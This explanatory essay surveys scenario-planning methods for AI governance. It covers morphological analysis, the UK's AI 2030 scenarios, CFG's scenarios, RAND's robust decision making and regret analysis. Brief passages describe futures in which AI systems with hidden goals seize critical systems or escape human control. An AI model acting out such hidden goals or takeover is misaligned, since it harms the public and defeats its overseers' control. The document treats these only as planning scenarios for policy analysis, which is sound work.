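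Some people have objected that the method's structure inhibits creative thinking. Ritchey answers that Zwicky designed it to push people to the limits of what they can conceive. Both could be right, since listing the combinations brings up strange ones and the consistency check gives people a reason to remove them.

### Cross-impact balances

Morphological analysis tests only whether two outcomes can exist together. In cross-impact balance analysis, which dates from 2001, experts also judge how strongly each outcome promotes or restricts each of the others, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the method with five people who may each agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations.

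In one of these combinations, Tom is indifferent, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds 3 to his score for agreeing, while Max's disagreement subtracts 2. Agreeing scores +1 for Tom, indifference 0 and disagreeing −1. Tom would not stay indifferent, so the combination is inconsistent. A combination is consistent only if nobody in it would score higher by changing their opinion, and just two of the 243 are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree.

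An AI version might replace the people with factors such as accidents, prices and adoption. If a serious accident counts 3 against wide adoption and low prices count 2 in favour, a scenario with an accident, low prices and wide adoption would fail, even though nothing makes it impossible. The method is stricter than a morphological check, and it picks up indirect influences. For example, Tom and Ray don't directly affect each other, but they hold the same opinion in both combinations that pass.

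Experts have more to rate with this method because influence can run in both directions. The country's five uncertainties would need 80 ratings instead of 40. Small differences in those ratings can also change the result. If Helen's influence on Tom were 2, his scores would tie at zero and his indifference would pass. Climate researchers have still found the method attractive. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applies it to a widely used set of emissions scenarios, because critics thought the usual way of writing storylines lacked a proper consistency check and might have narrowed the range of futures.

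### The UK Government's scenarios for 2030

The first British AI scenarios combined workshops with morphological analysis. Officials prepared them quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with help from over 70 experts in universities, industry and government. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) says the group clustered 27 uncertainties into five: how capable AI becomes, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The officials gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, an "unrealistically binary simplification" that they needed to keep the number of combinations manageable.

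The five axes produced 32 combinations. The officials tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting. The officials only then wrote full narratives and restored the detail they had removed. They scored the results from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

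| Scenario | Open access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The scores are more varied than a two-axis grid would allow. AI is highly capable in two scenarios, but people use it little in one and everywhere in the other. The open access and safety columns, though, are correlated. Both scenarios with open access have unsafe AI, and all three with tightly controlled access have fairly safe AI. The experts may have considered safe open models implausible, or they may just have voted for other futures. A minister who used this set to test the open-model fund would not see how it performed if open models were safe, or if large companies'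 closed models were dangerous.

Cooperation never scores above 3 in the scenarios, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. The Government Office for Science names stronger international collaboration as one of a few "low regret" areas, because the challenges in the scenarios are harder to manage without it. That may well be true, but the scenarios include no world where countries already cooperate closely, so they can't show how much further effort would help in such a world.

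Some of this follows from the officials' deliberate choice to leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. They also avoided largely benign scenarios because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. They acknowledge that it is implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. The scenarios are therefore starting points for a stress test, and a reader who took them as forecasts for Britain would be too pessimistic.

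The UK Government published a rewritten set in June 2026. It separates job losses from the use of AI, which makes six uncertainties, and gives each a five-point scale. On paper this allows 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. The ends of the scales are relative to what seems plausible by 2030, so even the lowest score for capability means AI that is substantially better than today's. The new set has five scenarios:

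- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows after 2028 and AI companies lose value in a market correction. AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors.
- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows here too, but open models nearly catch up with closed ones. Many countries benefit, and so do criminals, because attacks generally outpace defences.
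- **Augmented Growth.** AI can do most tasks of a remote worker, but people stay involved in most decisions. Allies agree on safety standards and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy.** AI reaches a similar level, but firms remove people from most tasks. The systems are generally safe, but many office workers lose their jobs and most of the profit goes abroad.
- **Take-Off.** From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China race each other, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control over critical systems.

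The officials again left out British policy, and they did not assess how likely each scenario was. They added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and it partly fills the gap in cooperation. In Take-Off, a few developers control the dangerous systems, so controlled access is no longer linked to safety.

Two other combinations are missing. The only scenario built around open models still has poor security, and the only one in which progress takes off is also the one in which AI escapes control. If a department's policy fails in that second scenario, the department can't tell whether the cause is the speed or the AI's hidden goals. The grid in the previous section separated these two causes, as Rapid Boom and Losing Control. The officials also generally assume that more capable AI will be used more widely, though they concede that this could be wrong.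 The first edition included an exception, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which was rated 5 for capability and 2 for use.

### From 25 parameters to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its five scenarios in 2025. It began with 25 parameters that could change an important decision about AI, and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. It dropped some as "upstream", meaning they mattered mainly through their effects on the core nine. A Chinese move against Taiwan, for example, would matter through chip supply and rivalry with America. It dropped others as "downstream", including job losses, which CFG thought would depend largely on how autonomous AI became.

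Unlike CFG, British officials made job losses a separate uncertainty in 2026, because the same amount of AI use could either replace workers or help them. CFG was writing mainly about the control of advanced AI, so its choice makes sense, but a labour ministry would find the British list more useful.

The nine core parameters are useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, alignment that works on systems too advanced for people to supervise, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open models, an escalating race between America and China, and an international safety agreement. CFG treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and listed four exclusions. CFG applied these as rough guides, but treating them as strict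 rules shows how many combinations each one removes.

| What CFG excludes | Its reason | Type of reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no safety agreement | These can't all be true | Inconsistent | 448 |
| A US–China race without automated AI research | AI would probably not become a security priority | Implausible | 336 |
| Neither automated AI research nor alignment for advanced systems | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | Irrelevant | 280 |
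| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | Irrelevant | 210 |

The first rule removes one of the eight combinations of its three parameters, so 7/8 remain. The second and third rules both involve automated research, so they have to be counted together. If AI research is automated, all four combinations of race and alignment survive. If it isn't, only the one with no race and solved alignment does. Together, these two rules leave five of eight combinations, or 5/8. The fourth rule removes a quarter. This leaves 7/8 × 5/8 × 3/4 × 512 = 210 combinations.

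Supposed contradictions account for only 64 of the 302 combinations removed. CFG removes another 112 because it finds them implausible, a judgement that a critic could dispute. Governments can race to build something that doesn't exist yet, as America did with the atomic bomb. They might spend heavily on AI because they expect it to automate research, even before it does.

CFG removes the last 126 combinations on different grounds, because it thinks they matter less to policymakers. It says that powerful open models might match closed ones without causing large-scale harm, and that it left this future out "not because it is unlikely" but to concentrate on misuse and keep the number of scenarios manageable. That is sensible for a warning, but a government deciding whether to restrict open models needs to know what it would lose if they turned out to be harmless. The British sets also leave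 this future out, so the minister with the open-model fund would find the case against the fund in all three sets and only part of the case for it.

The third rule has a similar drawback. Applied strictly, it excludes Faulty Tools, the story of slow progress and unsolved alignment that exposed the flaw in the reporting duty. CFG has a stricter standard for alignment than the story does, since it requires a method that would work even on systems humans cannot supervise, but a planner who followed the rule would still have discarded a useful test.

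Two of the rules also conflict with CFG's own definitions. CFG's list of parameters defines a narrow American lead as the leading American developer being less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but the explanation of the rule defines it as America being at least a year ahead. Under the second definition, the combination isn't contradictory, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. Under the first, a developer that is a year ahead of everyone can't be American. The combination could still occur if that developer were Chinese, so the rule excludes Chinese dominance as if it were inconsistent.

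The other conflict concerns open models. CFG says it drops the futures without misuse, but the code printed beside that explanation is "Guardrails against misuse = 0", which marks the futures where guardrails fail. Following the code would delete the misuse cases that CFG wanted to keep. The count would still be 210, since either version removes a quarter, but the remaining futures would differ.

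The four rules also allow some odd futures. In 84 of the 210, AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster but can't reliably carry out the multi-step tasks of an ordinary office job. CFG may well have used its judgement to drop these when it sorted the rest.

CFG next grouped the surviving combinations into about ten stories and showed drafts to 20 experts from outside industry. Their comments changed the set. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, for example, and added a second ending in which the rivalry simply lasts. The finished work has five scenarios with two endings each:

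- **Plateau.** AI runs short of good data and investors lose interest. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes a last, very large training run. In one ending the gains are small, AI shares crash, and people go on using cheap and helpful products. In the other the run succeeds, a rival releases an open model of similar ability, and hackers remove its safeguards.
- **Big AI.** A few companies sell capable agents that still need human oversight. The agents either drive growth at the expense of workers or leave even governments unable to challenge the companies.
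- **Diplomacy.** A major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs.
- **Arms Race.** America and China compete with state backing, and end up either at war or in a lasting standoff.
- **Take-off.** AI automates AI research and goes on to superintelligence.

The good ending of Plateau nearly restores the harmless open models that CFG had excluded, though the companies in it release mostly older or smaller ones. CFG started with nine parameters and 512 combinations, but it presents the whole set of scenarios on two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete. The result is close to a two-by-two grid, except that CFG considered the other seven parameters before choosing what to emphasise, and a reader who disagrees with that choice can go back to the list.

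### Too many combinations to read

Hua and Belfield, by contrast, took the uncertainties mostly one at a time in their study of European competition law. According to Convergence Analysis, four of these had three values each: the most important input, the speed of progress, the capability of AI and the number of developers. The fifth, which covered whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete, had six values, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), their short version of the study on Verfassungsblog, concludes that the law would remain a strong tool in some scenarios and could be much weaker in others.

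Considering one factor at a time shows a lawyer which changes to watch for. But a merger rule that might cope with either very fast progress or a single dominant developer could still fail if both occurred, because competition would be gone before the regulator finished its case. Checking pairs of factors would have required 126 judgements from Hua and Belfield, which is a lot of work for two people but feasible.

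Convergence Analysis describes how Kilian, Ventura and Bailey listed 14 dimensions of advanced AI, from the type of system to the region that leads. The dimensions have 47 values in all, which make 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers surveyed experts about each dimension and used computer-based morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

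This reduces a huge space to a short list, but it probably leaves out futures that hardly any expert expects, because Kilian and colleagues selected futures around expert forecasts. British officials wanted their final five to be diverse, so they could still include a future that few people expected. Convergence Analysis likewise concludes that the four scenarios are only as good as the forecasts behind them. This may make the method less useful to planners who turned to scenarios because experts disagree about AI.

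### What is objective about it

Zwicky believed his method could derive all the solutions to a problem "in an unbiased way". Once the planners have fixed their parameters, values and rules, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same surviving combinations. But people choose the parameters, decide where the extremes lie, judge which pairs can coexist, and vote on or group the survivors at the end. The British officials needed all these choices to get from 27 uncertainties to five scenarios. The calculation also can't add a parameter that nobody proposed, such as the location of training runs, which was missing from the country's first grid.

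Experiments could help show how much these choices matter. In 1998 Ritchey was planning trials in which different groups would check the same morphological box. If the groups struck out roughly the same pairs, their judgements would reflect something about the problem; otherwise, the final scenarios would depend heavily on who took part. Without such a comparison for AI, the 13 combinations that remained out of 32 should not be treated as a finding about the future.

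A more modest advantage of the method is that other people can see what the planners left out and why. A workshop that writes four stories by instinct usually leaves no comparable list of the futures it rejected. With CFG's list, someone who thinks harmless open models deserve attention can drop the fourth rule and get 280 combinations instead of 210. Ritchey goes further and claims that the check exposes careless definitions, because people can't judge a pair until they agree on what the words mean. CFG's definitions still conflict in two places, but readers can find the conflicts because CFG printed its rules.

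### Letting computers generate the set

Recent projects have given more of this work to AI. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how future human technology might look from a great distance, used the language model Claude to argue for and against the consistency of pairs. People made the decisions, scoring each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). A model can quickly supply arguments for hundreds of pairs, but those arguments may reflect the assumptions of the people whose writing it was trained on.

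Polyscene, which Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses automated planning, an older branch of AI, to search for sequences of events that obey stated rules. The analyst describes the starting situation, the possible events, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst then picks the drivers that distinguish outcomes and sets a limit on the number of events. The program returns one story for each different outcome it can reach within that limit.

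Polyscene's stories include a sequence of events. Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances only list outcomes that fit together, so someone still has to explain how the world reached them. Polyscene can also reject a story because of the order of its events. In a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, for example, the producers' embargo can't continue after their cartel has split, even if every event in the story was possible when it happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that language models, by contrast, write smooth scenarios that often don't stay consistent.

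The first test of the program covered conflicts among six countries, starting from their relations on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which makes 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight stories, in which five of the 15 pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries by 1 January 2026, and each was the final event in one of the stories. A second test, on shipping, produced a set of stories for the Suez Canal that included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024.

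The program did much better than chance, since five pairs drawn at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. A fairer comparison is with a person who named the five most hostile pairs in 2021, who would also have beaten chance. The researchers also designed the test after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced their choice of countries and events.

Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the program doesn't favour likely or familiar futures over others. But the analyst chooses the limit on events, which excludes any future that takes more steps to reach. For advanced AI, somebody would also have to list the possible events and what each one leads to, and experts disagree about this. The program would explore the consequences of that list more thoroughly than a workshop could, but it would miss any future that depended on an event not on the list.

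An analyst can rerun the program whenever conditions change, which matters for AI because a set of scenarios can become outdated within months. They can also generate far more futures than anyone could read. British officials and CFG discarded most of their combinations partly because policymakers can only deal with a few scenarios. Planners who want to find out where a plan fails can keep hundreds or thousands of futures and have a computer test the plan in each one.

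## Testing plans across many computed futures

Robust decision making is a method of testing a plan in hundreds or thousands of computed futures and then describing only those in which it fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they want planners to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking "What will the long-term future bring?"

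Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, run policy analysis "backward", starting with a plan and searching for the futures that determine whether it succeeds. Government advisers usually agree on a best estimate of the future and then calculate the best policy for it. Lempert and colleagues accept that this works when the predictions are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people argue about the projections instead of the plans, or adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Lempert and colleagues also avoid relying on a few hand-picked scenarios, which they think can look arbitrary or biased.

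Testing plans across many futures relies on people agreeing on a plan without agreeing about the future, which is often possible. Two officials who disagree about climate change may both accept a water plan that costs little if the climate stays the same and saves a lot if it doesn't.

### From a plan to the futures where it fails

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan. The agency intended to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it hadn't considered climate change. Two years later RAND helped the agency test the plan.

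In robust decision making, the people involved first agree on their goals, their options and the main uncertainties, and say what would count as failure. The agency decided that the plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of any water shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The analysts considered six uncertainties about such things as the future climate, the price of imported water and whether the agency would meet its recycling goals.

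Next, the analysts build a computer model that calculates how the plan performs under any set of assumptions, and they run it many times. The agency's plan failed in 120 of 200 cases. The analysts chose the cases to cover a wide range of assumptions and didn't claim to know how likely each was, so this result doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

The third step is scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a short description of the futures where the plan fails. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice in which the plan mostly succeeds. A few conditions, such as "rainfall drops by more than a tenth", can then describe the futures that remain. If analysts trim a lot, the plan fails in nearly all the remaining futures, but they will also have cut away other futures where it fails. Adding conditions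 can make the description more accurate, but also harder for a manager to remember.

The water agency's plan did reasonably well unless three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into underground stores fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Analysts who varied one factor at a time, as Hua and Belfield mostly did with competition law, could have concluded that the plan was safe.

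In this school, those three conditions are the scenario. Planners in the Shell tradition choose their axes before they test a plan, whereas Lempert and colleagues use the test to find which uncertainties matter to that plan. A different plan for the same region could therefore have different scenarios.

The last step is to compare ways of fixing the weakness, and then repeat the process with the improved plan. The agency considered keeping its plan but checking every five years whether projected demand exceeded supply, and taking corrective action if the gap passed a set size. This reduced the failures from 120 to about 30. Adopting every available improvement at once would have prevented nearly all the failures, but it would have been the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the five-yearly checks, along with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which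 left 25 failures.

Nearly all of the gain came from the promise to check and respond. The modeled agency always notices the gap and acts, but a real agency might put off an expensive correction. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis won over customers who doubted climate change, and that many other water agencies began using the method. This is some evidence that managers find the method useful, but it comes from the people who did the work and doesn't show that the plan saved money.

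The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams on the Colorado River, has since used these methods in a much larger decision about new rules for its reservoirs after 2026. Scientists expect the river to get drier but don't agree on the odds of any particular flow. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of a draft review from January, combines 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels to produce 1,200 futures for each option, running to 2060. It measures robustness as the percentage of futures in which an option meets a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that, the dam can no longer generate electricity.

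They then looked for the conditions under which each option failed. Under an option called Supply Driven, the lake would probably drop below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. (An acre-foot supplies about two households for a year.) The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. A water manager can use this result without estimating how likely different river flows are, because it means the option will probably fail unless the coming decades are wetter than the recent past. The analysts tested one measure of river flow at a time to keep the results easy to read, so they could have missed a combination of conditions like the one in the Inland Empire.

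The seven states that share the river still couldn't agree on how to divide it, and in August 2026 the federal government imposed its own plan. KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026) reports that California, Arizona and Nevada lose 1.25 million acre-feet a year, while the four upstream states face no mandatory federal cuts. Lempert and colleagues argue that their method helps people with different expectations agree. But knowing when a plan fails doesn't settle who should give up water, which was largely what the states were arguing about.

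### Regret in four AI futures

The water agency could count failures because it had clearly defined failure. Counting is less useful when some failures are much worse than others, so analysts often compare plans by regret, which is the best payoff available in a given future minus the plan's payoff in that future.

Suppose a government has to decide how fast to expand its use of advanced AI. It considers four futures: AI progress plateaus, is steady, is fast with aligned systems, or is fast with misaligned systems. The table shows invented payoffs, with regrets in brackets.

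| Plan | Plateau | Steady progress | Fast and aligned | Fast and misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand fast | 8 (0) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | −20 (25) | 25 |
| Hold back | 3 (5) | 2 (7) | 1 (9) | 5 (0) | 9 |
| Expand in stages with triggers | 6 (2) | 7 (2) | 7 (3) | 0 (5) | 5 |

If AI is fast and misaligned, for example, the best payoff is 5, from holding back. Expanding fast has a payoff of −20, so its regret is 5 − (−20) = 25. The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the staged plan, although it isn't the best plan in any of the four futures.

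Other rules select other plans. A government that only wanted to make the worst outcome as good as possible would hold back, because the worst payoff from holding back is 1, compared with 0 for the staged plan and −20 for expanding fast. A government that wanted the plan that does best in the most futures would expand fast. The plan chosen by any of the three rules could reasonably be called robust, so planners who use the word need to say which rule they mean.

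Minimax regret can also pick a different winner when a bad option is added. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on advanced AI, which has a payoff of 12 if AI is fast and misaligned and −5 in every other future. The ban won't be chosen, because its largest regret is 15. But it raises the best available payoff in the misaligned future from 5 to 12, so the staged plan's regret there also rises from 5 to 12. The largest regret from holding back is still 9, so holding back now wins. A defender of the rule could say that the government learned from the proposal how much better it could do in that future. Still, it seems strange that adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice between two others.

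Another way to compare the plans is by expected payoff. Let p be the chance that AI is fast and misaligned, and let the other three futures share the remaining probability equally. Expanding fast has an average payoff of 9 in those three futures, so its expected payoff is 9(1 − p) − 20p, or 9 − 29p. Holding back gives 2 + 3p, and the staged plan gives about 6.7 − 6.7p. Expanding fast is best when p is below about 10%, the staged plan is best from there to about 48%, and holding back is best above that.

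The government therefore doesn't need a precise value for p, only an estimate good enough to determine whether p is above or below the threshold. Advisers who put p at 15% and 40% should recommend the same plan, even though they disagree a great deal about the future. Advisers at 5% and 15% are closer together but should recommend different plans, so their disagreement is the one worth investigating.

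The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If the government's loss from misaligned AI were 200 instead of 20, expanding fast would be best only when p is below about 1%. Minimax regret leads to the staged plan in either case, so it can't be used to work out how much more cautious a government should be when the possible disaster is larger.

A threshold of this kind influenced a debate in the US Congress. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress promised to cover part of the losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the promise, and members wanted to know whether doing so would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertainties and found that two mattered most. One was the chance of an attack causing more than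 $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 2001. The other was how much a future Congress would pay to owners without insurance.

The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing, and concluded that the promise would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that almost any other assumption reversed this conclusion, because without the promise more owners would go uninsured and ask for help after an attack. Members therefore only had to decide whether a future Congress would refuse to pay anything, which many people thought unrealistic, and not predict how much it would pay. Congress renewed the promise, and Lempert and colleagues believe that their analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

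### Adaptive plans and triggers

The staged plan and the water agency's final plan are both adaptive plans, which specify what to do now, what to watch, and what to change if a particular signpost appears. Their value depends on whether people see the signpost and respond. In the example, the staged plan has a payoff of 0 if AI is misaligned, because its triggers stop the expansion before the worst happens. If the government ignored the triggers and the payoff fell to −15, the plan's largest regret would be 20, and holding back would become the best plan by that measure. The staged plan remains the best only if its payoff in that future is above −4.

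Some adaptive plans are revised on set dates instead of when a trigger is reached. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announces a ten-year framework that covers a wide range of possible reservoir operations and within which officials will write later rules. KUNC expects new rules every two years. A fixed date is hard to dispute and doesn't require anyone to agree on a threshold, but a review every two years could easily come too late for AI.

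*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, applies adaptive planning to AI. It reviews forecasting methods and draws lessons for policy, but doesn't run plans through a computer model. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised the text. The report assesses the progress of the companies that made these models, among others, which is a reason to look closely at its arguments.

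The report suggests two triggers, either of which would require governments to revise any plan that assumed AGI was a long way off. The first is AI that can complete several-week software projects without human help. The second is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that different policies should respond to different evidence:

- **Security.** Governments should act when someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, without waiting for a product. A model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so officials need access to systems before release.
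- **Jobs.** Governments can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages before they pay out more support. But they have to build the system in advance, because new unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up.
- **Research and skills.** Governments should invest continuously, whatever they believe about the date of AGI, because stopping and restarting is expensive.

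The country in the earlier example had tied its income support to unemployment, which fits this advice. Its reporting duty would also give officials some of the early access that the security policies need.

However, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires", which would set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and that no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. They also think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Their triggers therefore commit a government only to reconsidering its plans, which is weaker than the usual commitment to carry out a decision made in advance.

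Their evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. Governments may have done little after those milestones because they hadn't committed to anything beforehand, and a government that has only promised to reassess can reassess and do nothing. The objection about circumstances is more convincing, especially for drastic measures. A reasonable compromise might be to make modest, reversible steps automatic, such as a three-month pause on releasing new open models, and to leave decisions like nationalising a company to ministers.

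A more practical problem with the 50% trigger is that people could measure the share of AI research done by AI in hours, in tasks or by the value of the results, and get different answers. If AI ran nearly all the experiments at a company while people chose every research question, the company could report a figure well above or well below half. Sarma and colleagues say that AI companies are in the best position to measure this and may not want to disclose what they find. A government that relies on the trigger would therefore need a legal right to the data. Drescher (2026) adds in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* that where everyone keeps such information secret, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to react.

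### Very few studies of advanced AI

Hardly anyone seems to have run a quantitative analysis of this kind on advanced AI. Drescher, who proposes a consultancy or a free software model to do it, wrote in June 2026 that computational exploratory modelling was still missing from AI governance. That is one person's impression, not a systematic finding, but the closest AI studies don't do a full analysis either. The British government and CFG tested nothing against most of the combinations they generated, and Polyscene doesn't calculate how well a policy performs in each of its stories.

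Drescher thinks the subject is too complicated for ordinary scenario planning. In one example, China might attack or blockade Taiwan in any of three ways, and any of four things could happen to the island's chip factories. That makes 12 combinations, before accounting for what the United States has stockpiled or whether the Dutch government would restrict exports of chip-making machines.

Engineers understand how a reservoir works, so the Colorado analysts could concentrate on how much water would flow into it. Similar studies of AI are probably lacking because nobody has an equally trusted model of how a safety law changes what AI companies do, or of how extra research affects the chance of misalignment. Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty to include disagreement about the best model. For AI, analysts would need to run several rival models, perhaps one in which automated research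 keeps accelerating and another in which chip shortages slow it down.

### A model contains only the futures its equations allow

Critics can object that a thousand computed futures may be less varied than they look, since they all come from the same equations. The reporting duty from the earlier grid provides a simple test. Its threshold goes out of date because the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving. Suppose the duty fails once a developer can match a system at the original threshold with less than a quarter of the computing power. The analysts are uncertain how long each halving takes and how long the regulator will take to lower the threshold. Two halvings leave a quarter, so the duty fails whenever the regulator's delay is more than twice the halving time.

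If the analysts spread their futures evenly over halving times of 4 to 16 months and delays of 6 to 36 months, the duty fails in 53% of them. If they assume that a halving takes at least 8 months, it fails in 40%. The percentage depends on the ranges they choose, but the condition for failure is the same in both cases. At the halving time of about eight months that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the regulator has 16 months to act. Analysts therefore have good reason to pay more attention to the conditions that scenario discovery finds than to the share of futures in which a plan succeeds.

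In a larger model, even the conditions can depend on the analysts' choices. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, a study of water rights on the Colorado, points out that most analyses treat every value in a range as equally likely and every factor as independent. These seemingly neutral choices can bias which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust. In the reporting example, fast progress might also overwhelm the regulator, so short halving times and long delays would occur together. Both percentages assume that the two are independent, so the analysts would have to recalculate them.

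Like the first grid, the equations leave out the possibility that developers might train their models abroad, so no number of runs would show the duty failing for that reason. The terrorism case shows how much such an omission can matter, since the official estimates changed sign once RAND allowed for a future Congress paying uninsured owners. Someone had to notice the missing factor before the extra runs could show how much it mattered.

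Defenders can fairly reply that people who write stories also leave things out, and that equations are easier to check. A critic who thinks of foreign training runs can add them to the model and retest every plan, which is harder with four finished stories. But a large number of futures can give planners false confidence, particularly if they all come from the same model. Drescher recognises this risk in the proposal for shared software. Think tanks that now make different mistakes might start to make the same ones.

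For now, governments could use the method on narrower AI questions where they have some trust in the equations, such as how often to lower a reporting threshold or how large a fund they would need to support workers through different rates of job loss. Nobody yet knows how to write the equations for a model of whether humanity keeps control of superintelligence.

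## The forecasters' case and the dispute over probabilities

People can estimate the odds of an event without having equations for it, and forecasters think planners should do so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the most to make this case. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the case to the 1980s, when Tetlock saw eminent analysts reach opposite conclusions about the Cold War and wondered what made them experts. He began asking experts for numerical forecasts that events could prove wrong, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than chance. But in the tournaments he ran afterwards, the most accurate 2% of volunteers, whom Tetlock and his colleagues call superforecasters, mostly stayed accurate in later years.

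### Odds that nobody states

Any plan has to weigh futures against one another. With the payoffs in the regret table, for instance, a government should expand its use of AI fast only if the chance of fast, misaligned AI is below about 10%. Ministers who expand fast without giving a probability are still betting that it's low, but nobody can question their estimate beforehand or score it afterwards.

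Planners who avoid numbers usually use words such as "plausible" or "likely", which people interpret differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested some critics' reply that a number only adds false precision. It found that 888,328 geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the few broad categories that words like "likely" convey. The OECD paper's "likely" therefore probably loses some information, even if its experts could only have given rough figures.

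### Why detail misleads

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argue that adding detail to a scenario's storyline makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Detailed scenarios could therefore reduce the range of futures people consider, even when planners wrote them to expand it.

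Their argument relies on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. It is a mistake because every future in which both events happen is also a future in which the first one happens. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found professionals making it at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked half of the 115 participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

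The problem gets worse as a story gets longer. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 80% each, it is about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing could easily conclude that the whole story will probably happen.

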